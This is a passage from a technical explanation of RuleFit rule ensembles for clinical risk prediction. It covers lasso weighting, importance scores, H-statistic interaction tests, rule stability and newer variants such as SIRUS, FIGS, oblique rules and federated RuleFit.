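The final model is

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k r_k(x) + \sum_j b_j l_j(x_j)$$

The lasso chooses all the weights together by minimising

$$\sum_i L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_k |a_k| + \sum_j |b_j|\Big)$$

where $L$ measures the error for one patient. There is no penalty on the starting value $a_0$.

The choice of $L$ depends on the outcome. For numerical outcomes, Friedman and Popescu use squared error or a version that is less sensitive to outliers. For yes-or-no outcomes, they code death as 1 and survival as −1, limit predictions to between −1 and 1, and use squared error. A prediction of 0.2 then means a 60% probability of death. The invented model instead follows pre, which uses the same error measure as logistic regression, so the weights add up to log-odds.

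Unlike the linear terms, the rules keep their original scale of 0 and 1, so that the penalty is harsher for very rare rules. If two rules produce the same standard deviation in the predictions, and one has a support of 50% and a weight of 0.2, the other, with a support of 1%, needs a weight of 1.0 and receives five times the penalty. In a data set of 1,000 patients, the rarer rule would apply to only ten people, and its apparent effect could easily be chance. A rule that covers 99% of patients has the same problem, since only ten people show what happens when it doesn't apply.

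In medicine, a drawback of the lasso is that it may drop a rule for a rare but real danger, though it can keep such a rule if the effect is strong enough. In Friedman and Popescu's model of house values in 506 Boston districts, the lasso kept a rule that covered only five districts, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. It gave the rule a weight of $10,100, which is a lot to base on five districts.

Friedman and Popescu choose the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest error in cross-validation or on a separate sample. By default, pre chooses the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Fokkema and Strobl report that this gives shorter models that predict equally well or better.

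Fokkema warns that the cross-validated error from this step is probably too optimistic, because the trees that supply the rules were already fit to every patient's outcome, including those of the patients held back for testing. A fair estimate requires repeating the whole procedure, including growing the trees, without the test patients.

According to *FIRE* (2023), the lasso selects poorly among highly correlated rules, which small trees produce in large numbers. It also can't shorten a rule by removing one of its conditions. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a method that can do this had a larger advantage over RuleFit when the trees were deeper.

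All of this assumes that the outcomes in the formula are what actually happened to patients. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) instead fitted RuleFit to the predictions of a random forest, which makes the rules a post-hoc explanation of the forest. A hospital that buys a "RuleFit model" should ask whether the developers fitted it to patient outcomes or to another model's predictions.

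### The original accuracy tests

Friedman and Popescu's main test used 100 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 records, 40 inputs and a different randomly generated formula. The noise had the same variance as the signal. They compared RuleFit with a popular form of gradient boosting that Friedman had developed, and with ISLE, which uses the lasso to weight whole trees. RuleFit and ISLE used the same 500 trees, so any difference between them came from breaking the trees into rules. Each tree had six end nodes, which gave 5,000 rules, and the lasso typically kept about 10% of them.

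For numerical outcomes, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average and was the best method, or close to it, on nearly every data set, though another method clearly beat it on about five. Friedman and Popescu then split each outcome at its median to create a yes-or-no target, and RuleFit had the lowest error rate on almost every data set. With rules from only the first 200 trees, RuleFit was still competitive with boosting on numerical outcomes and substantially better on yes-or-no outcomes.

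These results were good evidence in 2008 that a model made of rules could match the best tree methods, but they are weaker evidence about hospital data. The simulated inputs were independent and followed a bell curve, while clinical measurements are often strongly correlated. Half of the simulated cases were positive for the yes-or-no outcome, whereas deaths are usually much rarer. The error rate also doesn't measure calibration. Because every tree had the same number of end nodes, the test could not measure the benefit of random tree sizes.

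Fokkema's later results were less favourable to RuleFit. A standard random forest was more accurate than the original RuleFit program on each of four small real data sets, which had 330 to 683 records each. On the only medical one, about breast cancer, the difference was negligible, with an AUC of 0.992 for the random forest and 0.987 for RuleFit. Fokkema used default settings for almost everything, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

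Friedman and Popescu also measured how much accuracy came from rules with more than one condition. They used the Boston housing data and a simulated data set with 5,000 records and 100 inputs, eight of which affected the outcome. The table gives the average absolute error on new data as a share of the error from always guessing the median.

| Terms in the model | Simulated data | Boston housing |
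|---|---|---|
| Linear terms only | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Linear terms and one-condition rules | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Linear terms and rules of any length | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In the Boston data, most of the improvement came from one-condition rules, which can describe curved effects but not interactions. Longer rules helped much more in the simulated data, whose formula contained strong interactions. A developer whose model performs just as well with one-condition rules should probably use them, because they are easier to read.

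The full models had 351 terms for the simulated data and 215 for Boston. In the main test, 10% of 5,000 rules would be about 500. Each rule is simple, but nobody could work through that many at a bedside. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) notes that a random forest can also be written as a sum of rules, but that people don't usually consider it interpretable because it is so large.

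### Adding rules up or letting one rule decide

Rule-based prediction is older than RuleFit, but many earlier methods let a single rule decide each case. RIPPER and CN2 are two examples. They build a list by sequential covering:

1. Find a rule that picks out patients who had the outcome, such as those who died.
2. Remove the deaths that this rule covers from the training data.
3. Find the next rule in the remaining data, and continue in the same way.

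The algorithm then puts the rules in order, and a new patient gets the prediction of the first rule that applies. C4.5 Rules, another early method, takes its rules from the end nodes of one large tree and shortens them, but it also uses only the first rule that applies.

An invented list for intensive care might read:

- If lactate is above 4 and age is 70 or over, the risk is 45%.
- Otherwise, if systolic pressure is below 90 and urine output is low, the risk is 25%.
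- Otherwise, the risk is 6%.

The 76-year-old with a lactate of 5 has a risk of 45% on this list. If the patient's blood pressure and urine output fall, the risk remains 45%, because the list uses only the first rule that matches. In the invented RuleFit model, the second rule adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and the risk rises from 43% to 62%. A list could include a separate rule for patients with all four problems, but it would need another rule for every combination that matters.

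A list is quicker to use because the doctor can stop at the first match and has nothing to add up. However, each rule after the first applies only to patients who didn't match the earlier ones. The 25% risk in the example is for patients with low blood pressure and low urine output, excluding the oldest patients with high lactate, who matched an earlier rule. Rearranging RuleFit's rules changes nothing, but the doctor has to check every rule. The later rules in a covering list are also learned from fewer cases, whereas the lasso fits all of RuleFit's weights at once to all of the training patients.

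Ordered lists of rules are still used. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes Bayesian rule lists, which stay short because they use a prior that favors simplicity.

Friedman and Popescu didn't test RuleFit against rule lists, so their accuracy results don't show which form predicts better. Based on earlier comparisons, Fokkema thought that sequential covering would probably perform worse than boosting, but Mairhöfer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They compared 12 methods of approximating a random forest, including RuleFit and inTrees, which builds an ordered list from the forest's branches. For categorical outcomes, inTrees performed best overall on the benchmark data. The ranking partly rewarded agreement with the forest, so it doesn't directly test how well each form predicts patients' outcomes.

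## Reading rules, variables and interactions from a fitted rule ensemble

The invented intensive care model has four terms, so a doctor can read all of it. Real rule ensembles can have hundreds, so a reader needs to know where to start. Friedman and Popescu score each term by how much it changes the predictions, divide each rule's score among its variables, and use partial dependence to find the variables that interact.

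### How much each rule matters

The global importance of a rule is the size of its weight multiplied by its standard deviation:

$$I_k = |a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$$

where $a_k$ is the weight and $s_k$ is the support. For a linear term with coefficient $b_j$, the score is $|b_j|$ times the standard deviation of the winsorised variable. Both scores are standardised coefficients.

Suppose 10%, 20% and 25% of patients meet the three invented rules, and lactate has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column is for the 76-year-old with a lactate of 5 and normal blood pressure and urine output.

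| Term | Weight | Global importance | Importance for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$: lactate above 4 and age 70 or over | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| $r_2$: systolic pressure below 90 and low urine output | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| $r_3$: age below 50 | −0.6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Lactate (linear term) | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The scores are in log-odds. The first rule has a much larger weight than the second but only a slightly higher global score, because fewer patients meet it. If 1% of patients met the first rule, its score would fall to 0.12, but it would still multiply the odds of death by 3.3 for those patients. A doctor looking for rare dangers should therefore check the weights as well as the ranking.

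### Reading one patient's prediction

The importance of a term for one patient depends on how far that patient is from the average:

$$I_k(x) = |a_k|\,|r_k(x) - s_k| \qquad\qquad I_j(x) = |b_j|\,|l_j(x_j) - \bar l_j|$$

Here $\bar l_j$ is the average of the winsorised variable. The score is how much the patient's prediction would change if the analyst replaced the term with its average contribution. For the 76-year-old, the first rule scores 1.2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.08 and the linear term scores 0.3 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.75.

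To score a variable, Friedman and Popescu add its linear term to an equal share of every rule that uses it:

$$J_l(x) = I_l(x) + \sum_{k:\ x_l \text{ in } r_k} \frac{I_k(x)}{m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of variables in rule $k$. Lactate gets all of its linear term and half of the first rule, so it scores 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29. Age gets the other half of the first rule and all of the third, for a score of 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69. Blood pressure and urine output score 0.08 each.

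The same formula gives each variable a global score when applied to the terms' global scores. Lactate scores 0.78, age 0.44, and blood pressure and urine output 0.16 each. An analyst can also average the individual scores over a group, such as the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

These scores don't show whether a term raised or lowered the risk, so the explanation is more useful with the signs restored. The four terms change this patient's log-odds by +1.08, −0.16, +0.15 and +0.75 from the model's average of −2.12, which gives the prediction of −0.30. The second rule lowers the patient's risk relative to the average because some patients have both low blood pressure and low urine output, and this one doesn't.

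### Why a rule that does not hold can matter

The third rule, "age below 50", adds nothing to the 76-year-old's total but still has an importance of 0.15 for this patient. The rule lowers the log-odds by 0.6 for a quarter of patients, so the average reduction across all patients is 0.15, which this patient does not get.

The analyst could also replace the rule with "age 50 or over", give it a weight of +0.6, and lower the starting value from −3.0 to −3.6. Every prediction would stay the same, but the 76-year-old would now meet the rule. The importance score is 0.15 with either wording, as it should be.

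The effect is larger when nearly everyone meets a rule. In Friedman and Popescu's model of Boston house values, one rule covers 88% of districts and lowers the predicted value by $2,270. Its importance is about $270 for a district that meets it and $2,000 for one that doesn't. Software that shows doctors only the rules a patient meets could omit the main reason for an unusual prediction.

### Problems with sharing credit equally

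Suppose a rule requires an age of 70 or over and a temperature below 42°C. Almost every patient meets the temperature condition, so it hardly affects the predictions, but temperature still gets half of the rule's importance. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Hypothesis-free discovery from epidemiological data by automatic detection and local inference*, use a similar example to argue that these variable importance scores can mislead.

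They also show that a variable's importance score adds up the sizes of effects that partly cancel. Their example has a linear term $x_1$ and a rule that adds 1 when $x_1$ is below −1, which offsets some of the linear term's effect at low values. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, adding the rule lowers the standard deviation of $x_1$'s total contribution from 1 to 0.81 but raises its importance score from 1 to 1.37.

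Spadaccini and colleagues recommend Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, which divide a rule's effect according to what each condition contributes. Suppose 20% of patients have a lactate above 4 and 40% are aged 70 or over. For the 76-year-old, the calculation considers the conditions of the first rule in both orders:

- If lactate comes first, it raises the chance that the rule holds from 10% to 40%, and age then raises it to 100%.
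- If age comes first, it raises the chance from 10% to 20%, and lactate then raises it to 100%.

Lactate contributes 30 percentage points in one order and 80 in the other, an average of 55. Age contributes an average of 35. Multiplying these averages by the rule's weight of 1.2 gives lactate 0.66 and age 0.42, whereas an equal split would give each 0.54. Lactate gets more credit because fewer patients meet its condition. In the temperature example, temperature would get almost no credit.

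The original scores are also unsuitable for significance tests. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that because these scores can't be negative, a confidence interval would almost always exclude zero, even for a variable with no effect. Shapley values avoid this problem because they can be positive or negative.

### Measuring interactions with the H-statistic

Two variables can appear in the same rule without interacting. Suppose one rule adds 1.2 for patients aged 70 or over with a lactate above 4, and another adds 1.2 for patients under 70 with a lactate above 4. Together they add 1.2 for everyone with a lactate above 4, whatever their age. Friedman and Popescu therefore look for interactions in the predictions of the whole model.

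If two variables don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves. The H-statistic measures how far the model departs from this:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\bar f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \bar f_j(x_{ij}) - \bar f_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i \bar f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

Each function is first shifted so that its average is zero. $H^2$ is then the share of the joint effect's variance that the separate curves don't explain. For the earlier product model $f = x_1x_2$, both curves are flat when the inputs range from −1 to 1, so $H^2$ is 1. When the inputs range from 0 to 1, the curves explain most of the variance, and $H^2$ is only 1/7.

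A second version tests whether one variable interacts with any of the others, and a third tests for interactions among three variables that pairwise interactions don't explain. All three work for any model that returns predictions, but they are slow. With 10,000 patients, a single pair can require about 100 million predictions, so analysts often use a small sample of patients, which makes the estimates less precise.

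### Separating real interactions from chance

A fitted model usually contains some interactions that arose by chance, so $H$ is rarely exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu estimate how large it would be without any real interactions, using a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a model in which each rule uses only one variable, so that it can't contain interactions.
2. Create artificial outcomes from this model. For a numerical outcome, add its shuffled errors to its predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, draw each patient's result at random using the predicted probability.
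3. Fit the full model to the artificial data with the original settings, and calculate $H$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original $H$ with the artificial ones.

In their demonstrations, they repeated this ten times and subtracted the average artificial $H$ from the original. Ten repeats give a rough idea of the chance level but can't support a strong claim of significance, because the original $H$ would be the largest of the 11 values about 9% of the time by chance.

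Correlated variables can also make interactions hard to identify. If risk curves upwards with creatinine, one model might represent the curve with creatinine alone and another with rules that combine creatinine and urea. Their predictions could be almost equally accurate, but only the second model would appear to contain an interaction.

Friedman and Popescu discourage such rules by changing how the trees grow. When the algorithm considers splitting on a variable already used higher on the same branch, it multiplies the expected improvement by a number $\kappa$ greater than 1. Suppose a branch has already split on creatinine, and the next split would improve the fit by 0.05 with urea or 0.04 with creatinine. If $\kappa$ is 1.5, creatinine's figure becomes 0.06 and the algorithm chooses creatinine again. Urea can still enter the model through other rules. Friedman and Popescu recommend the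 largest $\kappa$ that doesn't make predictions less accurate, since too high a value would also suppress real interactions.

### A test in which irrelevant variables ranked first

Greenwell and colleagues proposed a different interaction statistic, based on their partial dependence importance score. To test whether lactate and age interact, an analyst calculates lactate's importance at each fixed age and takes the standard deviation of the scores. The analyst then does the same for age at each fixed lactate level and averages the two standard deviations. The statistic is high if lactate matters much more at some ages than at others.

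They compared their statistic with $H$ on Friedman's test problem, where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. For a boosted tree model, their statistic ranked this pair first. $H$ ranked the pairs $(x_8, x_9)$ and $(x_7, x_{10})$ highest, although none of these four variables affects the outcome, and it seemed to miss the real interaction.

The likely cause is the denominator of $H$. For two irrelevant variables, the joint effect is close to zero, so a tiny random interaction can account for most of it. Ridgeway, in *interact.gbm*, the documentation for the function that calculates $H$ in the software Greenwell and colleagues used, warns that the statistic is unstable when the variables' separate effects are weak. Consider the model

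$$y = ax_1 + bx_2 + cx_1x_2$$

For independent inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the statistic simplifies to

$$H^2 = \frac{c^2}{a^2 + b^2 + c^2}$$

$H$ is 0.33 when two variables have separate effects of 1 and an interaction of 0.5, but it is 1 when they have no separate effects and an interaction 50 times smaller, at 0.01. In Friedman's problem, the separate curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ capture about 84% of the variance of their joint effect, so even a perfect model would give an $H$ of only 0.40 for this pair. Noise could easily produce a higher value.

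In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) repeated the test with a random forest and 1,000 records. $H$ detected the real interaction this time, but it also showed several strong interactions among irrelevant variables. Most of these false interactions disappeared when the researchers removed the denominator and used the square root of the average numerator. This supports the explanation for the false interactions, but results from a random forest can't show exactly why $H$ missed the real one in the boosted trees.

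The R documentation for *h2_pairwise* also recommends removing the denominator when comparing pairs. The result is in the same units as the predictions, so a large value means a large effect. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions, which gives every pair the same denominator and so ranks them the same way as using no denominator. They also advised calculating $H$ only for variables that are important overall. Greenwell and colleagues report the raw $H$ values without a bootstrap comparison. That comparison might have exposed the false interactions, because irrelevant pairs would probably have a high $H$ in the artificial data too.

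Greenwell and colleagues' statistic ignores the direction of an effect. Suppose a model predicts depression scores of 10 with therapy and 13 with a drug for married patients, and the reverse for unmarried patients. Treatment is equally important in both groups, and marital status is equally important under both treatments, so the statistic is zero even though the best treatment depends on marital status. By contrast, $H$ is 1 if the two groups are equally common and treatment is unrelated to marital status.

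Removing the denominator doesn't solve the problem of correlated variables. When Inglis and colleagues made $x_4$ and $x_5$ strongly correlated (about 0.92), the forest showed a moderate interaction between them that wasn't in the formula. In their boosted model of cervical biopsy results, based on records from 858 patients, the number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted infections had a fairly high interaction score, but their joint partial dependence plot was flat. It makes sense to check this plot before telling doctors that two risk factors interact.

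### Eight real variables in a model with 351 terms

Friedman and Popescu's 351-term model is a good test of these tools, because the formula behind its simulated data is known. Only eight of the 100 inputs affect the outcome:

$$y = 9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7 - x_8) + \text{noise}$$

These were the model's six most important terms, with scores rescaled so that the highest is 100:

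| Term | Weight | Support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ from 0.25 to below 0.75 | 0.57 | 49% | 100 |
| $x_1$ at least 0.35, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at least 0.45 | 0.79 | 15% | 99 |
| $x_7$ (linear term) | −0.81 | | 83 |
| $x_8$ (linear term) | 0.61 | | 63 |
| $x_6$ from 0.35 to below 0.85 | 0.34 | 51% | 61 |
| $x_4$ below 0.35 and $x_5$ at least 0.45 | −0.38 | 25% | 58 |

These six terms include all eight real variables and none of the 92 irrelevant ones. They also show roughly how each variable affects the outcome. No irrelevant variable had an overall importance above 5% of that of the real ones. With the chance level subtracted, the H-statistics correctly identified the interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and the one between $x_4$ and $x_5$. The result is impressive, but independent inputs and 50 records per input made the task easier than it would be with most hospital data.

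The weights are much less reliable than the ranking. In the formula, the outcome falls by 2.5 for each unit of $x_7$, but the weight of the linear term is only −0.81. Rules must supply most of the remaining effect, so reading the linear term alone would underestimate the effect of $x_7$ by about two-thirds. The partial dependence curve is a better guide because it includes every term that uses the variable.

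A missing linear term can also mislead readers. When Spadaccini and colleagues fitted RuleFit to a much noisier version of Friedman's test problem, RuleFit dropped the linear terms for $x_4$ and $x_5$, although both variables have linear effects. A reader could mistake the cutoffs in the rules that replaced them for real thresholds.

### 215 terms for Boston house values

The Boston model has 13 input variables but 215 terms. The most important is a linear term for the percentage of residents labeled "lower status" in the data set, with a score of 100. The age of the housing comes second, with 37.

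The rule that adds $10,100 in five districts ranks third in global importance, with a score of 36. It applies to districts very close to employment centres, with a high ratio of pupils to teachers and few lower-status residents. Its importance is about $10,000 for each of those five districts and $100 for every other district, so the global score doesn't describe either group well.

The rule is easy to read but hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the model, a high pupil-teacher ratio goes with lower house values. Here it probably just helps to separate the five expensive districts from the rest, but the variable still gets a third of the rule's importance. A clinical rule that covered 1% of patients could also combine conditions by accident, and a doctor might invent a medical reason for the combination.

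Near-duplicate rules also distort the ranking. One rule adds $2,260 if homes average more than 6.62 rooms and pollution is below a certain level. Another adds $1,300 if they average more than 6.64 rooms, with the same pollution limit. They score 35 and 19 and rank fourth and eighth, but merged into one rule they would score about 54 and rank second. Duplication affects the variable scores less, because they add up the credit from both rules.

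A rule ensemble with 215 or 351 terms is readable only one term at a time. At ten seconds per term, checking all 351 would take almost an hour, and the reader would still have to work out how overlapping rules combine. A list of the six most important terms is much easier to use, but those terms alone don't produce the prediction. The list is a summary, so, as with a post-hoc explanation, the reader needs to know how faithfully it represents the model. In a university thesis, Tsaousis tested RuleFit on six data sets and found that the best-performing settings left too many terms for a reader to understand the model as a whole.

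Deleting low-ranked terms is an unsafe way to shorten a model. Friedman and Popescu note that each score measures a term's influence with all the other terms present. If a hospital deleted the rule for high lactate and age 70 or over from the invented model, the 76-year-old's predicted risk would fall from 43% to 18%. The developers would have to refit the remaining weights and test the shorter model on new patients.

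## Methods that make rule ensembles shorter or more stable

The two main complaints about RuleFit are that its lists are often too long to read, like the 215 terms for Boston house values, and that a slightly different set of patients can produce a different list. The lists change because the lasso selects from many near-duplicate rules. If "lactate above 4.0" and "lactate above 4.2" predict almost equally well, adding or removing a few patients can change which one it keeps.

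Fokkema and Strobl left 40 people with missing values out of their depression data because multiple imputation would have produced several slightly different rule ensembles. Multiple imputation, a standard remedy for missing values, fills the gaps several times and analyses each completed data set.

An unstable list of rules can still predict well, because near-duplicate rules give similar predictions. But a doctor may distrust an updated model that uses different rules to predict the same risk, and a rule that doesn't reappear in a new sample is poor evidence about a disease.

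### Measuring whether the same rules come back

An analyst can measure stability by refitting the model:

1. Draw a random half of the training patients.
2. Repeat the whole procedure on them, including growing the trees and choosing $\lambda$.
3. Do this 50 times or so, and save each list of rules.
4. Calculate the overlap between every pair of lists, and average the results.

A common measure of overlap between lists $A$ and $B$ is the Dice–Sørensen index:

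$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If one list has 10 rules, another has 14, and they share six, the index is 12/24, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1.

If rules must match exactly, the index counts "lactate above 4.0" and "lactate above 4.1" as different rules. To avoid this, the analyst can round cut-points to the nearest decile before computing the index, or treat two rules as the same if at least 90% of the patients who meet either one meet both. Reporting how often each rule appears also helps, since a rule found in 45 of 50 lists deserves more trust than one found in six.

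The resampling scheme affects the stability score. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share 89% of their patients, so their lists will look more alike than lists from two hospitals would. Random halves share fewer patients, but each list comes from only half the data, which may make the final model look less stable than it is. Stability also means little without accuracy, because a method that always returned the same useless rule would have a stability score of 1.

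### Trees that stop before they fit noise

Fokkema's pre package grows trees using a statistical test to choose each splitting variable, and it stops splitting when no p-value is below 0.05. The original RuleFit trees have no such test, so they produce more rules that reflect chance.

Fokkema also tested pre on the four small data sets where random forests beat the original RuleFit, drawing 250 resamples of each data set and testing on the records left out of each resample. Lower squared error is better.

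| Method | Boston house values (squared error) | Ozone levels (squared error) | Breast cancer (AUC) | Radar signals (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pre | 13.4 | 17.8 | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Original RuleFit | 12.5 | 20.4 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Original RuleFit, shortened by forward selection | 15.0 | 24.7 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Random forest | 11.4 | 17.0 | 0.992 | 0.979 |

The models from pre were much shorter than the lasso models from the original RuleFit program, even when both programs chose $\lambda$ in the same way. They were also more accurate on three of the four data sets, although the difference was sizeable only on the ozone data. Forward selection, which adds terms one at a time, made RuleFit's models even shorter than pre's but less accurate on all four data sets. Improving the candidate rules therefore looks safer than selecting more strictly from poor ones.

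Fokkema thinks the stopping test probably explains the shorter lists, but the programs also differ in other ways, such as how they set tree size. The shorter lists took longer to compute, averaging 24 seconds per model compared with two seconds. Refitting the model 50 times to check stability would take about 20 minutes instead of two.

The package can also force every rule's weight to be positive. The starting value is then the lowest possible risk and each rule adds to it, which is easier to follow than a mix of adding and subtracting. Analysts can also include rules they already know to be predictive.

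### Keeping the rules that recur across a forest

SIRUS, from Bénard, Biau and colleagues, aims directly at stability. They describe the version for numerical outcomes in *Interpretable random forests via rule extraction* (2021). SIRUS changes the cut-points, the selection of rules and the weights:

1. Allow splits only at a few quantiles of each variable, typically the deciles.
2. Grow a large random forest of very shallow trees, so that each rule has at most two conditions.
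3. Count the share of trees that contain each rule, and keep the rules whose share exceeds a threshold.
4. Remove rules that the more frequent ones make redundant.
5. Give each rule two outputs, the average outcome of the patients who meet it and the average of those who don't.
6. For a yes-or-no outcome, predict the plain average of the rules' outputs. For a numerical outcome, use a penalised regression with no negative weights.

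SIRUS limits the cut-points so that near-duplicate rules become the same rule, and their counts are added together instead of split among them. Bénard and colleagues measured stability with the Dice–Sørensen index and proved that, under their assumptions, it approaches 1 as the number of patients grows. In their tests, SIRUS produced shorter rule lists than RuleFit, with far more overlap between refits, but RuleFit usually predicted somewhat better.

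Averaging can also distort the predicted risks. Suppose a list has ten rules and a patient meets only one, which gives a 45% risk of death. If the other nine each give a risk of 8%, the prediction is 11.7%. The model may still rank patients well, but the analyst would need to check calibration and probably rescale the risks. Also, because the cut-points are deciles, none falls within the top tenth of a variable's values, so SIRUS could miss a rise in risk that begins at the 97th percentile of potassium.

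### Horseshoe priors instead of the lasso

The lasso shrinks the weights of strong and weak rules alike. In the simplest case, a penalty that cuts a weight from 0.4 to 0.1 also cuts one from 1.5 to 1.2. Nalenz and Villani's HorseRule replaces the lasso with a horseshoe prior, a Bayesian assumption that most weights are close to zero but a few may be large. This prior shrinks the weights of weak rules heavily and those of strong rules very little.

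For rule $k$, the prior is

$$a_k \sim N(0,\ h_k^2\tau^2), \qquad h_k \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0, A_k), \qquad A_k = \frac{2\min(s_k,\ 1-s_k)}{m_k^2}$$

where $\tau$ controls the overall shrinkage, $s_k$ is the rule's support and $m_k$ is its number of conditions. The exponents in $A_k$ are adjustable, and these are common settings. A rule with one condition and 50% support has an $A_k$ of 1, while a rule with three conditions and 5% support has an $A_k$ of 0.011. The data must therefore provide much stronger evidence before a rare, complicated rule gets a large weight.

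Fokkema notes that researchers have found horseshoe estimates to be more accurate than lasso estimates, but that the horseshoe never sets a weight to exactly zero. To shorten the list, the analyst still has to choose which terms with small weights to drop.

### Growing a few trees together

Fast interpretable greedy-tree sums (FIGS), introduced by Tan, Singh and colleagues in 2022, grows several small trees at the same time and adds up their predictions, instead of generating hundreds of rules and then selecting some. At each step, it adds the split that most reduces the remaining error, either in any existing tree or as the start of a new one. It stops after a number of splits that the analyst sets in advance. FIGS is part of imodels, a free Python package of interpretable models.

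Suppose the risk rises when lactate is above 4 in patients aged 70 or over, and rises separately when low blood pressure coincides with low urine output. FIGS can describe this with two trees of two splits each. A single tree would need eight splits, because it would have to repeat the blood pressure and urine splits in each of the three groups that lactate and age create.

In its developers' tests, FIGS did particularly well when limited to fewer than about 20 splits. But it never revises a split, so a few patients can change an early split and, as a result, all the later ones. FIGS therefore does more to shorten a model than to stabilize it. It also lacks the linear terms that RuleFit uses for steady trends.

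### Conditions that combine several variables

An ordinary condition compares one variable with a cut-off. An oblique condition compares a weighted sum of variables with a cut-off, and doctors already use some of these. A body mass index of at least 30 is the same as

$$\log(\text{weight}) - 2\log(\text{height}) \ge \log(30)$$

*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* gives an example from an American health survey, where a diabetes model learned a condition resembling body mass index from the logarithms of the variables. Rules that treat weight and height separately would need many steps to approximate the boundary this condition defines.

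The method builds one rule at a time and refits all the weights after each addition. It finds each rule's condition with a logistic regression that separates patients whose outcome the current model underestimates from those whose outcome it overestimates, giving more weight to larger errors. A lasso penalty limits how many variables enter the condition.

*Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity by adding up the rules, the conditions and the variables in each condition. The rule "lactate above 4 and age 70 or over" has a complexity of five. On all ten data sets tested, each with at most 500 training records, oblique rules reached the same test error as ordinary boosted rules with less complexity. Median complexity was 13 for oblique rules and 32 for boosted rules on the breast cancer data, and 7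 and 41 on the diabetes data.

The 2026 tests were stricter, and the advantage was smaller. They covered 14 data sets, with up to 3,000 training records each, and used cross-validation to choose settings. To reach an error 25% below that of a model with no rules, the oblique method needed the least complexity on seven data sets and ordinary boosting on five. For breast cancer, the two methods needed almost equal complexity, at 6 and 7. When the target was 75% below, oblique boosting needed a complexity of 9, RuleFit with oblique trees needed 33, and ordinary boosting usually failed to reach the target within the limit of 100.

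These scores make oblique rules look simpler than they are, because they count a coefficient as no harder to read than a cut-off. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its measure reflects the memory needed to store a model, not the effort of working through it. Few people could check "0.31 × lactate + 0.02 × age is at least 2.7" in their heads. Restricting the coefficients to whole numbers between −5 and 5, as the paper suggests, would make this easier. The coefficients of correlated variables, such as creatinine and urea, could also shift from one sample to the next, so shorter oblique lists may well be less stable.

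### One variable per rule

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the conditions instead. For a yes-or-no prediction, it allows each numerical variable at most two rules, one for low values and one for high values, so 20 blood tests can produce at most 40 rules. It tries cut-offs at every fifth percentile outside the middle of the range, tests whether patients beyond each one have an unusual outcome rate, and keeps the cut-off with the largest effect on each side. A penalised logistic regression then sets the rules' weights.

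In a liver disease data set, one rule covered patients with bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL, about five times the upper limit of normal. Of these patients, 58% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35% overall. Zhao and Welsch warn that such cut-offs are not diagnostic thresholds.

The drawback is that FlagGAM's standard model cannot represent interactions. Its AUC was lower than RuleFit's on all six data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, though only by 0.001 to 0.014. In FlagGAM, a missing value triggers no rule, and the model handled incomplete records better than RuleFit did. When Zhao and Welsch randomly deleted half of the test values in three data sets, the average AUC fell by 0.039 for FlagGAM and 0.063 for RuleFit.

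This is stability against bad data, which is different from finding the same cut-offs in a new sample. Randomly deleted values are also easier to handle than the missing values in hospital data, where doctors often skip a test because a patient looks well or is too ill to wait for it. FlagGAM can add a rule for whether a value is missing when that predicts the outcome.

### Sharing cut-points between hospitals

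Several hospitals may want to build one model without pooling their records. If each grows its own trees, one may split lactate at 3.9 and another at 4.1, which fills the combined list with near-duplicates. Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2026), in *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data*, adapted RuleFit to avoid this:

1. Each hospital counts its patients in narrow ranges of every variable and adds random noise to the counts.
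2. A central server adds up the noisy counts and estimates quantiles, which become the shared cut-points.
3. Each hospital grows boosted trees on its own patients, splitting only at these cut-points, and sends the rules to the server.
4. The hospitals fit one lasso model together by exchanging updates to the weights instead of patient records.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients divided among five hospitals. The results below use 128 ranges per variable.

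| Shared cut-points per variable | Terms (linear formula) | AUC (linear formula) | Terms (curved formula) | AUC (curved formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 318 | 0.967 | 408 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 204 | 0.962 | 210 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.949 | 147 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 93 | 0.901 | 105 | 0.800 |

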